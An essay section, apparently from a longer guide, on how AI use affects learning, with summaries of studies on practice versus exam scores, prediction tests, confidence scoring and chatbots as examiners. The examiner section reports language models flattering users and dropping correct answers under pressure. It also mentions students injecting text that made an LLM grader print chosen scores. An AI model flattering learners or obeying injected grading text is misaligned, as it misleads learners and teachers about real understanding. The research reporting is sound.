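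Teachers face the same difficulty when students agree with one another. In Peer Instruction, Mazur's teaching method, students answer a question alone, discuss it with their neighbours and answer again. More of them usually get it right the second time, but some may simply have adopted a confident neighbour's answer. Michelle Smith and colleagues therefore gave genetics students another question on the same idea to answer alone after the discussion. According to Means, their answers supported the view that the discussion had improved understanding as well as spreading the right answer.

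### Practice marks and exam marks

Once a chatbot can solve the problems, a finished problem set is little evidence that the student understands them. The clearest experiment is the school mathematics study that Koch cited, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute sessions with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others also had a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. A third set of classes had a version that the researchers had given the correct solutions and common mistakes, and had instructed to give hints instead of answers.

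The ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores by the 17% that Koch reported. That is about 5 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations, from an average of 32 in the classes without AI. Each exam problem was very similar to a practice problem, so a pupil who had worked through the practice could have solved much of the exam by matching the two. Many pupils with the chatbot hadn't done enough of the practice to do that. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?"

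The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which answered these practice problems correctly only about half the time. On problems where its reasoning tended to be wrong, the pupils' practice marks were much lower than on other problems, but their exam marks were hardly any lower. They seem to have lost out because they did less of the work, not mainly because they learned the chatbot's mistakes.

In practice, pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than pupils without AI, while pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher. In the exam, the pupils given hints did about as well as pupils without AI, so the hints removed most of the harm but did not improve learning. These pupils still believed they had done better in the exam, and they had no reason to doubt it from their practice marks.

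Logic puzzles show a similar gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. People chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been slower from the start. But people's rate with the AI was systematically higher than their later rate without it.

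Over months, homework can stop measuring learning. After the Chinese pupils whom Strömberg and colleagues followed took up AI, their monthly exam scores fell by 20% over six months or so, while their homework scores rose by 18%. Losses in the entrance exams for high school and university took about two years to reach their full size of 24% and 18%, respectively. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* adds that among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher scores did worse in exams, so homework would have misled a teacher about which of these pupils were learning most.

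The study was observational, since pupils decided for themselves when to start using AI. They reported the month in a survey in June 2025, in some cases long afterwards, although their teachers had told them to check the registration dates in their apps. Before that month, their scores had followed the same trend as those of pupils who never took up AI. A pupil might still lose interest in school and take up AI at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that a fall of 20% in six months almost never happened to pupils who weren't using AI. Even so, the loss is suspiciously large. It is about 0.7 standard deviations of marks in one subject, more than three times the loss in Turkey.

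*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports similar evidence from the United States, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by about 27%. Graph problems, which students have to work on in the program itself, showed no such fall. The difference disappeared under supervision. FutureEd, an education think tank, notes that the researchers couldn't see what else was on students' screens, so they can't prove that AI was responsible. But if students had simply become faster at word problems, they would have been faster under supervision too.

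### Ways of using an assistant

Learning with an AI assistant doesn't always reduce what people learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers complete two short tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools new to all of them. Half had a chat assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the concepts. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, where the researchers did the work, reports that those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The developers with the assistant weren't significantly faster.

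Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
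| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no assistant. All twelve asked for explanations and seem to have used them to follow what the code did. The slowest people scored lowest and spent their time sending errors to the assistant. People without AI met more errors and had to fix them themselves, which may be why the largest gap between the groups in the quiz was on questions about finding errors.

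The groups are very small, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the developers chose how to use the assistant. Someone curious enough to ask why the code worked might have scored well anyway. On average, developers without the assistant rated their own learning higher than those who had it, so here their sense of their learning agreed with the quiz results.

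*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with many more people, 1,222 in total. In the largest, 667 people solved three easy fraction problems alone, then 11 more with or without GPT-5, and then three without help. GPT-5 had the solution to every problem, and people could get it by typing "answer?". On the last three problems, those who had worked with GPT-5 solved 71% and the others 77%. In a reading comprehension experiment, the gap was larger, 76% compared with 89%.

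Liu and colleagues' first experiment found the widest gap, 57% compared with 74%, probably in part because of how they chose whose results to count. They left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that check by asking it. This and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people with GPT-5 and 43 of the 163 without it, so the group without it lost more of its weakest members. In the largest experiment, they avoided this by choosing people based on the three problems at the start.

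In that experiment, 61% of the people with GPT-5 said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while people who had never had GPT-5 skipped 7%. Another 27% had used it for hints or clarification, and they solved 76%, almost the same share as people without it. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used it, and they solved 89%, more than any other group. GPT-5 can't explain the higher score of people who didn't use it, so people who chose to use it in different ways must also have differed in other respects, even though the three problems at the start had shown no clear difference. Asking for hints instead of answers may therefore matter less than these scores suggest.

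People did the last problems right after the researchers took away GPT-5 without warning, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Some may have given up out of annoyance rather than because they had become worse at fractions. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

A test without help is also hard to arrange. In two pilot studies, Shen and Tamkin told some participants to work without AI, but 35% of them in one study and about 25% in the other used it anyway. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. People who test themselves at home have nobody to deceive, but an open chatbot is most tempting when a problem gets hard. They can avoid the temptation by working on paper with their devices in another room and checking their answers only after finishing the whole set.

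## Prediction tests

A prediction test lets a reader check their understanding of an explanation that comes without exercises, as most do. The reader chooses a case that the explanation left out, writes down what they expect to happen, and then checks what happens. The test takes a few minutes and, unlike rereading, can produce a wrong answer that the reader will notice.

### A test from start to finish

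Peter could have run one on the evening he read the chatbot's explanation, without waiting for his friend's question. He would need to do six things:

1. Choose a case that changes something the explanation took for granted. The chatbot's refrigerator presumably had its door closed, so Peter imagines it open.
2. Write down an outcome that could turn out to be false. "The room will cool" will do, but "the refrigerator will affect the temperature" fits almost any result.
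3. Write down how likely that outcome is. Peter puts 90%.
4. Write down the reason. Peter writes "a refrigerator makes cold, and the open door lets it out".
5. Find out what happens, from an experiment, a calculation or a reliable source.
6. If the prediction was wrong, find the part of the reason that made it wrong.

Because Peter wrote down his reason, he can trace the miss to "makes cold", which was not in the chatbot's explanation, instead of learning only that he was wrong about one room. TU Delft's *Predict Explain Observe Explain*, a guide for physics teachers, also recommends asking students to explain their predictions. Learners should count a right prediction with a wrong reason as a miss.

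After a wrong prediction, more than one correction may fit the result. Peter might decide that the room warmed because the open refrigerator door overworked the motor and made it hot. Another explanation is that the refrigerator moves heat from its interior into the room and also releases the electricity it uses as heat. To test which is right, he needs a case where the two explanations predict different results, such as the same room with the door closed. If overwork were the cause, the room would stay at the same temperature, but it still warms, as the second explanation predicts.

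Sometimes the model is fine and the learner has misjudged the case, as Joan would have if somebody had read the thermometer too soon.

### Predict, observe, explain

Science teachers have used this procedure for more than forty years. Students predict the result of a demonstration and give their reasons, watch it, and then explain any difference between what they expected and what they saw. Kearney's *Classroom Use of Multimedia-supported Predict–Observe–Explain Physics Tasks* traces the procedure to the University of Pittsburgh, where Champagne, Klopfer and Anderson (1980) called it "demonstration, observation and explanation". Richard White and Richard Gunstone later promoted it as "predict–observe–explain" in *Probing Understanding* (1992).

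Kearney made video versions of these tests for Australian schools. In one, a boat sails at a steady speed and a ball drops from the top of its mast. Students predict whether the ball will land in front of the mast, behind it or directly below. It lands directly below, because it keeps the forward speed it had on the boat. A student can recite the law that a moving object keeps moving and still expect the ball to land behind the mast.

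*Prospective science teachers as e-learning designers* (Kearney, 2006) describes prediction tasks made by trainee teachers. One trainee filmed an electric fan blowing on the sail of a toy boat, then made a second task with the sail removed. Changing one thing at a time, as White and Gunstone advised, makes a wrong prediction easier to trace. If the fan is fixed to the boat, it pushes the boat backwards when there is no sail, as an aircraft propeller would. With the sail in place, most of that push cancels out. A student who predicts only one of the two results correctly knows to re-examine the effect of the sail.

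Some of the trainees worried about stopping after the observation. One pointed out that pupils could predict correctly and still hold a mistaken belief, and that pairs of pupils could pass their mistakes to each other. A surprising result also doesn't reliably correct a model by itself. In an earlier study that Kearney describes, Year 10 students worked through such tasks with a computer simulation of forces. Many changed their ideas, but when the researchers questioned them later, many had gone back to the old ones.

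### Seven demonstrations

Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004), in *Classroom Demonstrations*, tested whether predicting adds anything to watching. They showed seven physics demonstrations to a class of 133 premedical students at Harvard, in small weekly meetings. In one, two balls rolled along tracks with the same start and finish, but one track dipped in the middle. (The ball on the dipping track arrives first, because it travels faster through the dip.)

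Each week, some groups only watched the demonstration and heard the instructor's explanation, some also predicted the outcome first, and some both predicted the outcome and discussed what they had seen. Other groups didn't see the demonstration. The researchers rotated the groups, so every student took part in each arrangement about equally often. At the end of the semester, students had to say what would happen in the same seven situations and why.

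| What students had done | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seen the demonstration | 61% | 22% | none |
| Watched it | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Students who only watched the demonstration explained the physics hardly better than those who had missed it. When students also spent two minutes predicting the result, their gain over those who had missed it was about four times as large. Eight more minutes of discussion added little.

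Crouch and colleagues compared each arrangement with missing the demonstration rather than with only watching it. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between predicting and only watching about one time in nine for outcomes and one in six for explanations. Combining the two groups that predicted gives fairly strong evidence of a gain in outcomes but only borderline evidence of a gain in explanations. The experiment supports predicting, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table.

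The final test used situations that students had already seen, so it can't show that predicting helped them with new ones. The reason matters as well as the outcome. In the table, 77% of answers from students who had predicted and watched gave the right outcome, but only 30% gave a fully correct explanation, so most answers with the right outcome lacked one.

Most of the students' predictions in class were wrong. In the groups that predicted without discussion, only 26% were correct, yet these students did well months later. Predicting may also help people observe more accurately. In physics lectures, about one in five student reports of a demonstration don't match what happened, and students who predicted the outcome report it correctly more often.

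### Being wrong before reading

The psychologist Garvin Brod argues in *Predicting as a learning strategy* (2021) that a wrong prediction helps people learn because the right answer then surprises them, and people pay more attention to surprising answers. He and his colleagues asked people geography questions and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. People's pupils widened after a wrong answer if they had committed to it before seeing the correct one, but not if they saw the correct answer first and then said what they would have expected. In a similar experiment with football results, people remembered unexpected scores better if they had made a prediction beforehand.

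A wrong prediction is more surprising when the learner was confident. Brod describes the "hypercorrection effect", in which people correct mistakes they were sure of more often than mistakes they were unsure of. Peter, who was 90% sure, is therefore likely to remember the warm room. A learner who picks an answer at random benefits less from being wrong, which is why Brod distinguishes predicting from guessing. However, he limits his argument to learning simple facts and leaves open whether surprise works the same way when someone has to change a whole theory. *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information* (Brod, Greve and colleagues, 2022) also reports that predicting helps people learn results that contradict what they expect.

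Learners can also try to answer questions before reading an explanation. In *The Pretesting Effect* (2009), Richland, Kornell and Kao gave undergraduates a two-page text about a painter who lost his colour vision after a brain injury. Some had ten minutes to read it. Others spent two minutes trying to answer five questions about it, got 95% of them wrong, and then had eight minutes to read. On a test straight afterwards, the students who had tried the questions first got 75% right, counting only those they had first got wrong, while those who had only read got 56% right on the same five questions.

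Knowing what to look for didn't explain all of the gain. When the researchers printed the important sentences in italics for everyone, the readers who had guessed still scored higher, 71% to 54%. In another experiment, which tested readers a week after reading, those who had guessed scored 55% and the others 45%.

But the questions tested facts in the text, such as the name of the painter's condition, and students improved mostly on the questions they had guessed at. In the first experiment, they got 50% on questions they hadn't seen, no better than students who had only read. Guessing before reading therefore helps people remember particular answers. Answering questions after reading has better support as a way to learn to use an explanation on new cases. That support comes from Butler's experiments and from other studies that Hausman and Rhodes (2018) cite in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance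 Learning*.

A single session of questions may also not be enough. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had 89 statistics students attempt questions with a chatbot that withheld the solutions, then study the material. Over the next seven weeks, one group answered questions that the chatbot adapted to their earlier answers, another answered a fixed list without feedback, and a third asked the chatbot whatever they liked. On a final test with unfamiliar problems, the groups averaged 78, 75 and 67 out of 100, respectively. Chance could explain the gap between the fixed-list group and the group that asked whatever they liked, but not the gap between the adapted-question group and that same group.

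The students who chatted freely seem to have put in less effort, since raters judged that they worked seriously in only about half of their sessions. Everyone had attempted questions before studying, so the experiment can't show whether that helped. Students' scores at the start of the seven weeks didn't predict their scores at the end, which suggests that a 14-question test measured each student rather roughly.

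### Making a prediction and seeing the result

People don't necessarily feel less sure when they have to predict. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues showed people a program that estimated how likely borrowers were to miss a loan payment. A table listed 16 loan requests, with red cells for facts that had raised the estimated risk and blue cells for facts that had lowered it. Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part under supervision, and 107 took part online on their own.

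At several points, participants rated how well they understood the program on a scale from 1 to 7. They explored the coloured table, wrote an explanation of how the program worked, and then answered eight questions predicting its estimates. Six questions had five possible answers and two had three, so random guessing would give 1.9 correct answers on average. Finally, they saw how many they had got right and what the program had estimated.

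| When they rated their understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After making predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group's average confidence rating didn't change after they made the predictions, and the supervised group's rose slightly. The online group's rating fell by one point when they saw the results. On average, the online group had answered 2.7 of the eight questions correctly and the supervised group 2.9, both slightly better than guessing.

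The supervised group's ratings had already dropped after they wrote an explanation, as in Rozenblit and Keil's zipper experiment. The online group's ratings barely moved, perhaps because they spent less time writing (7 minutes compared with 11). The result matters most for people working alone at home, who are probably more like the online group.

There was no comparison group, so some of the final drop may reflect disappointment at a low mark rather than better judgment of what people knew. In the online group, even people who got five of the eight right lowered their ratings. Still, 69% of the online group and 85% of the supervised group agreed that the procedure helped them assess their understanding.

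### Five questions about a refrigerator

These five questions use the refrigerator described at the start. It draws 100 watts of electricity, removes 200 watts of heat from its cabinet and releases 300 watts at the back. The room is sealed and insulated unless otherwise stated.

| Question | Answer | A likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical rooms each have a closed, running refrigerator. In one, a pan of hot soup is in the refrigerator. In the other, it is on the table. Which room's air is warmer next morning? | The one with the soup in the refrigerator. The soup ends up colder, so it has given more heat to the room, and the motor has used more electricity. | The one with the soup on the table, because the refrigerator gets rid of the heat. |
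| Someone unplugs a cold refrigerator and opens its door. Is the air warmer or cooler an hour later? | Slightly cooler. The cold cabinet takes heat from the air and no motor adds any. | Warmer, because an open refrigerator warms a room. |
| A closed refrigerator with cold food in it uses 100 watts on average. Does a 100-watt electric heater warm the room faster? | No, they warm it equally fast. All the electricity ends up as heat in both cases. | Yes, because a heater is made for heating. |
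| A builder sets the refrigerator into the wall with its open door facing a cold garden and its back in the room. Does it warm the room faster than a 100-watt heater? | Yes, about three times as fast on these figures, because it adds heat from the garden to the heat from the electricity. | No, because refrigerators are for cooling. |
| All the coolant leaks out, but the motor keeps running for a week. Does the room get warmer? | Yes. The refrigerator no longer moves heat, but the motor still turns electricity into heat. | No, because nothing carries heat to the warm place any more. |

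Peter's sentence helps him little with any of these. If he had memorised the answer about the open door, he would get the unplugged refrigerator wrong. Someone who knew only that a sealed room gains whatever energy comes in through the plug would get the heater and the leak right, but would probably fail on the garden, where heat also comes in through the refrigerator.

Joan could answer all five by asking where heat enters and leaves the air in the room. She might still get the soup case wrong if she forgot that the soup ends up colder in the refrigerator than on the table. She would then have left out one of the things that hold heat, and she could add it and keep the rest of her model.

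### Scoring confidence

A learner who writes down a probability with each prediction can score the probability as well as the answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Count a prediction as 1 if it came true and 0 if it didn't, take the difference from the stated probability, square it, and average the results:

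Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Suppose a learner makes three predictions, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and only the second is wrong. The squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong) are 0.01, 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.27. Someone who always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. The learner did slightly worse than that despite getting two out of three right, because they were confident in the wrong prediction.

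The Brier score rewards honesty. If someone's chance of being right is p and they state a probability of q, their score will on average be

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

This is lowest when q equals p, so exaggerating or hedging worsens the expected score. A reader commenting on *Fake Explanations*, Yudkowsky's essay about the turned plate, suggested a simpler rule, in which a student states a certainty of x, gains 2x points for a right answer and loses x for a wrong one. Another reader worked out that anyone whose chance of being right is above one in three would do best to claim complete certainty. Under that rule, a teacher could not learn how sure students were from the numbers they wrote down.

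The formula also works for a whole test if someone gives the same probability for every answer and p is the share they get right. Suppose Peter answers the five refrigerator questions, says 80% each time and gets two right. His score is 0.4 × 0.6 + (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40. If he had said 40% each time, he would have scored 0.24, so overconfidence accounts for the other 0.16. If Joan also says 80% each time and gets four right, she scores 0.16, none of it from overconfidence.

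### How much a few questions can show

Five questions are enough to find a mistake but too few to measure understanding. Even on a test of ten questions with two possible answers each, someone guessing would get eight or more right 5.5% of the time. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and 56 of them have at least eight right (45 with eight, 10 with nine and one with ten). Someone who guessed on such a test for each of 20 topics would have about a two-in-three chance of scoring eight or more at least once.

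A short test is also unfair to people who know quite a lot. Someone who gets 70% of such questions right in the long run will score at least eight out of ten only 38% of the time.

Asking more questions makes a high score harder to get by guessing. Someone guessing on 20 two-choice questions gets at least 16 right only 0.6% of the time, even though 16 out of 20 is the same 80% as 8 out of 10. Making each question harder to guess helps even more. With four equally plausible answers to each of ten questions, a guesser gets eight or more right about once in 2,400 tries. Predicting a number, such as how many watts the room gains, is even harder to do by luck.

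These calculations assume that each question is a separate test. If one shortcut answers six of ten questions, those six work more like a single question for a person who knows the shortcut, so the test is closer to five questions than ten. Varying the cases so that any single rule fails on some of them, as one does on the unplugged refrigerator, therefore improves the test more than adding similar cases.

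### Questions that prove nothing

Some questions that seem to test understanding need only common sense. Most people would correctly say that a refrigerator uses more electricity in a hot kitchen, whether or not they knew why. In Crouch's experiment, students who had not seen a demonstration gave the right outcome 61% of the time. A learner can find such questions by answering every question before reading the explanation. If they get one right then, with a good reason, getting it right again afterward can't show that the explanation taught them something.

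A prediction also proves little if the learner has already seen the outcome. A chatbot may reveal it in passing, so it is safest to choose and write down the cases before reading its answer. Someone who has read the answers in the refrigerator table will need new cases next time.

### When nobody can watch the result

The predict-observe-explain procedure suits physics because a result, such as a ball landing, can come within a second. Joyce (2006) says in *Predict, Observe, Explain (POE)* that it works best with demonstrations that allow immediate observations. Learners can also check their predictions against a video or a reading, as in Australian National University's *Predict-Observe-Explain activity*, so a past event will work if they don't know how it turned out.

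Suppose someone reads that wages in England rose after the Black Death because the plague killed so many workers that employers had to compete for the rest. They could predict what happened to peasants in eastern Europe, then look it up. If they expected peasants there to gain too, they would be wrong about much of the region, where landlords tied peasants to the land over the following centuries. The explanation depends on workers being able to leave one employer for another. But the plague also seems to have killed fewer people in parts of the east, and historians still disagree about the causes. Closing the refrigerator door showed Peter which part of his model was wrong. This failed prediction can't do that, but it does show the reader what to ask about next.

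Learners can also predict past cases when a forecast would take decades to check. Someone who has read that birth rates fall as more girls go to school could pick a country they know little about, look up only girls' school enrolment in 1970 and 2000, and predict how much the number of births per woman changed. One country proves little, since birth rates also depend on income, child deaths and contraception, but the learner could try ten countries in an evening and score their confidence on all of them.

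In philosophy, a learner can predict what a thinker said about a case and then read the original. For example, someone who has learned that Immanuel Kant wanted moral rules everyone could follow might predict whether he would allow lying to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Kant said no in a 1797 essay. A correct prediction shows some grasp of his position, but it doesn't show whether he was right. Someone who predicted the opposite should read his reasons before deciding they misunderstood him, because some Kant scholars think his principles would permit the lie.

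## Using a language model as examiner

Peter would have had trouble writing his own prediction test, because he would have had to think of opening the refrigerator door. Someone who hasn't noticed that the warm place is the room is unlikely to think of a question in which the room matters. A chatbot can suggest twenty such questions in seconds. Like a human tutor, it can also hold back the answers, mark the replies and choose what to ask next, but it does some of these jobs much better than others.

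### Writing the questions

*AI-Based Assessment Tools in Pharmacy Education*, a review of research, reports that AI-written exam questions were generally accurate but lacked clinical nuance, and that an expert needed to check the wrong options in the multiple-choice ones. Those options matter because a student can get the question right by elimination if nobody would believe them. The Force Concept Inventory detects mistaken beliefs about force because its wrong options match those beliefs.

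When asked for a quiz, a chatbot can simply turn its own sentences into questions. If it asks where a refrigerator moves heat, a learner can get full marks by repeating "to a warmer place" from the explanation. The learner would learn more from a more specific request, such as "Ask me five questions that your explanation didn't answer. Change one condition in each, and don't comment until I've answered all five."

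Some university teachers have built this kind of request into their courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes one tool that recast the concepts from an exam in new real-world scenarios. Another set a short quiz before class, made students explain their answers, and asked follow-up questions before moving on. In the trial, the teachers' tools improved learning overall. But in 25 classes the AI explained course material or answered questions about deadlines and the syllabus, so the improvement may not have come from the quizzes.

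A model that has given a wrong explanation will probably repeat the error in its answer key. If a chatbot had told Peter that the motor turns electricity into cold, it would have marked him correct for repeating that on its quiz. He could ask a second model the same questions, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so two models can share an error.

### Withholding the answers

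A hint can easily give the answer away. Ashok Kumar and Lan found in 2024 that LLMs often revealed the solution when told to write Socratic questions, which are meant to lead a student to an answer without stating it. For example, if the model asks Peter, "Remember that the motor adds heat too, so does the room warm up?", he has nothing left to work out.

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between university students and AI tools. Most of the tools guided students with questions and hints instead of just giving answers. The paper reports that students ignored this guidance 49% of the time, reworded their request to get round it 21% of the time, and asked for the answer 18% of the time.

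These shares probably don't cover every hint. Kobler and colleagues also score resistance from 0 to 1, counting an ignored hint as 0.5 and a demand for the answer as 1. If the shares covered every hint, the score would be at least 0.43, but they report about 0.23. Students may therefore have accepted guidance more often than the percentages suggest.

Making the tutor stricter didn't obviously help. One biochemistry course used two tutors in turn. The first gave answers when students pressed for them and had a resistance score of 0.16. The second replied only with questions until students showed that they understood, and its score was 0.33. Students were closer to their exams by then, which may explain part of the increase.

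Studies that measured learning have found mixed results from withholding answers. In Turkey, Bastani and colleagues tested a chatbot that gave hints. It removed most of the harm done by an ordinary chatbot, but it didn't raise exam scores above those of pupils without AI. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* describes a discrete mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon University with two AI tools. Students who made more use of a chatbot that would reveal the answer did worse in exams, while those who made more use of a proof checker that never revealed it did better. The students chose how much to use each tool, so the keener ones may have preferred the checker.

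Other trials point the other way. In one that Contractor and Reyes review, students with unrestricted AI scored 0.04 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than students without AI, and those with a guided version scored 0.12 lower than students without AI. Chance could explain both differences. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam that paid for good results. Access raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first.

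*How Does Generative AI Support Inquiry-Based Learning?*, a systematic review, found only ten comparisons between AI designs, and their results were also mixed. Withholding direct answers and prompting students to reflect on their use of the AI each helped in some studies. The student's achievement level also matters, as does whether they choose to ask for help. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran two physics trials with 387 students in all. In the first, where students had to use the AI's hints, low achievers improved, while high achievers became less active in managing their own learning. In the second, where students asked for help when they wanted it, high achievers improved without this decline.

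A tool that withholds answers can help only students who would otherwise have copied them. For a student who is already trying, it may just delay the answer to a reasonable question. Someone studying alone usually knows whether they are likely to copy in a given session, and can choose between hints and a full explanation.

### Judging the reply

A chatbot that flatters learners does the most damage when it marks their explanations. Flattery is a known fault of language models, which companies train partly on people's ratings. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them, and judged a piece of writing more favourably when the user claimed to like it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering.

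In 2025, Chuck Arvin tested this effect in tutoring by simulating students' questions to five OpenAI models. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 15 percentage points when the simulated student mentioned a wrong answer, and rose by about as much when the student mentioned the right one. The effect was stronger in the smaller models. Companies have released better models since, but it is still safer to ask "What happens to the room?" than "The room cools, doesn't it?"

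LLMs can also miss what kind of mistake a student has made. Kobler and colleagues cite 2024 work in which an LLM-based method could pick out correct answers but couldn't tell error patterns apart. They also mention a course in which an LLM marked assignments and some students got high marks by writing text that made it print the score they wanted. People studying alone have no reason to do this, but they could get a generous mark by accident if they use the right technical terms. Edtech Insiders warns that the confident tone of AI feedback hides its errors.

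Approval from a lenient examiner is weaker evidence of understanding than approval from a strict one. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot approves 95% of the sound explanations it sees and 60% of the unsound ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that the learner understands by only about 1.6, while its disapproval divides them by eight. If it approved only 10% of unsound explanations, its approval would multiply the odds by 9.5. A learner who doesn't know how lenient the examiner is should give more weight to its criticism than to its praise.

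Learners can test a chatbot examiner by giving it a bad explanation. Peter could submit "a refrigerator makes cold, and the open door lets it out" as another student's answer and see whether the chatbot objects. Allan Brooks got an accurate verdict on his theory of numbers only when he described it to a different chatbot as a neutral hypothetical. It also helps to have the chatbot list the points a full answer needs before it sees the learner's answer, then say which are missing. A chatbot that is just asked to find mistakes may invent one.

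### Explaining in one's own words

An examiner that marks poorly can still help a learner by making them explain something. In 1994 Michelene Chi and colleagues had 14-year-olds read a text about the heart and circulation. They asked some to explain each sentence to themselves and had the others read the text twice. The pupils who explained improved more. Those who explained the most all ended up with a correct mental model of blood flow through the heart and lungs, while many of the others did not. The study had only 24 pupils, and explaining takes longer than reading.

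Unlike paraphrasing, explaining a text to oneself adds information that the text leaves out. A reader who says "heat goes to the warm place, which must be the air behind the refrigerator, because that's where the hot pipes are" has connected the text to a kitchen. A reader who can't say which place is warm has found a gap in their understanding. Researchers have since tried using chatbots to prompt such explanations.

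Eleftheriou and colleagues tested this with Deep3, a website that runs one LLM in several ways. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to one of four designs. The first was an ordinary chatbot that gave full answers. The second, called "future-self explanations", prompted people after each answer to explain what they had understood, then corrected their explanations. The third presented counterarguments and plausible wrong alternatives. The fourth gave hints, broke the subject into steps, and unlocked a full solution only after people had tried.

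Everyone had six to eight minutes to learn a university-level concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins on a balance. After each task they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher marked. The table shows how much each design raised marks compared with the ordinary chatbot, in standard deviations.

| Design | Concept | Puzzle |
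|---|---|---|
| Explaining what they had understood | +0.74 | +0.70 |
| Counterarguments and alternatives | +0.32 | +0.74 |
| Guided hints | +0.56 | +1.14 |

With about 21 people in each group, only one of the six differences, the gain from hints on the puzzle, is clearly larger than chance would produce. But the ordinary chatbot's users had the lowest average marks on both tasks, 1.90 out of 3 and 1.40 out of 4.

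Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept very highly, at 4.65 on average. People who had to explain the concept themselves gave the lowest ratings of any group, 4.32, and scored 2.36 out of 3. If both scales are converted to run from 0 to 100, the chatbot users rated their understanding at 91 and scored 63, while the explainers rated theirs at 83 and scored 79. The scales aren't really comparable, but the gap between rating and score was much larger for the chatbot users (28 points) than for the explainers (4 points). The explainers judged their understanding more accurately mainly because they had learned more.

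The designs differed in more than their names suggest. The ordinary chatbot gave longer answers, while the others kept to a paragraph or two and offered summaries and quizzes. Extra time could also account for some of the gain. The paper describes the explainers as faster on the concept task, but its statistics imply that they were slower. Eleftheriou and colleagues recruited people partly through personal networks and did not retest anyone later.

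People rarely pressed the hint and solution buttons, so the gain on the puzzle seems to have come from the conversation itself. The explainers wrote only around one explanation per task. One of them checked theirs by scrolling up to the chatbot's answer, which is a sensible way to correct an explanation as long as the learner writes it before looking, rather than copying the answer.

### Choosing the next question

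A good tutor asks about something the student can nearly do, which requires an estimate of what the student knows. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested how well an LLM makes such estimates. They used recordings of ten students thinking aloud while solving chemistry problems in tutoring software. At each of 630 steps, GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that the student would get the next step right. Sometimes it had only the student's last remark, and sometimes also the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

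The students got about 36% of the steps right. GPT-4.1's estimates averaged 69% when it had only the remark and 83% when it had everything, so more information made the overestimate larger. The estimates also hardly distinguished steps that students got right from steps they got wrong, with an AUC of 0.53 for the remark alone and 0.57 for everything, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers asked for a yes or no instead, the model was right 54% of the time with the remark alone and 53% with everything. Always predicting a mistake would have been right 64% of the time.

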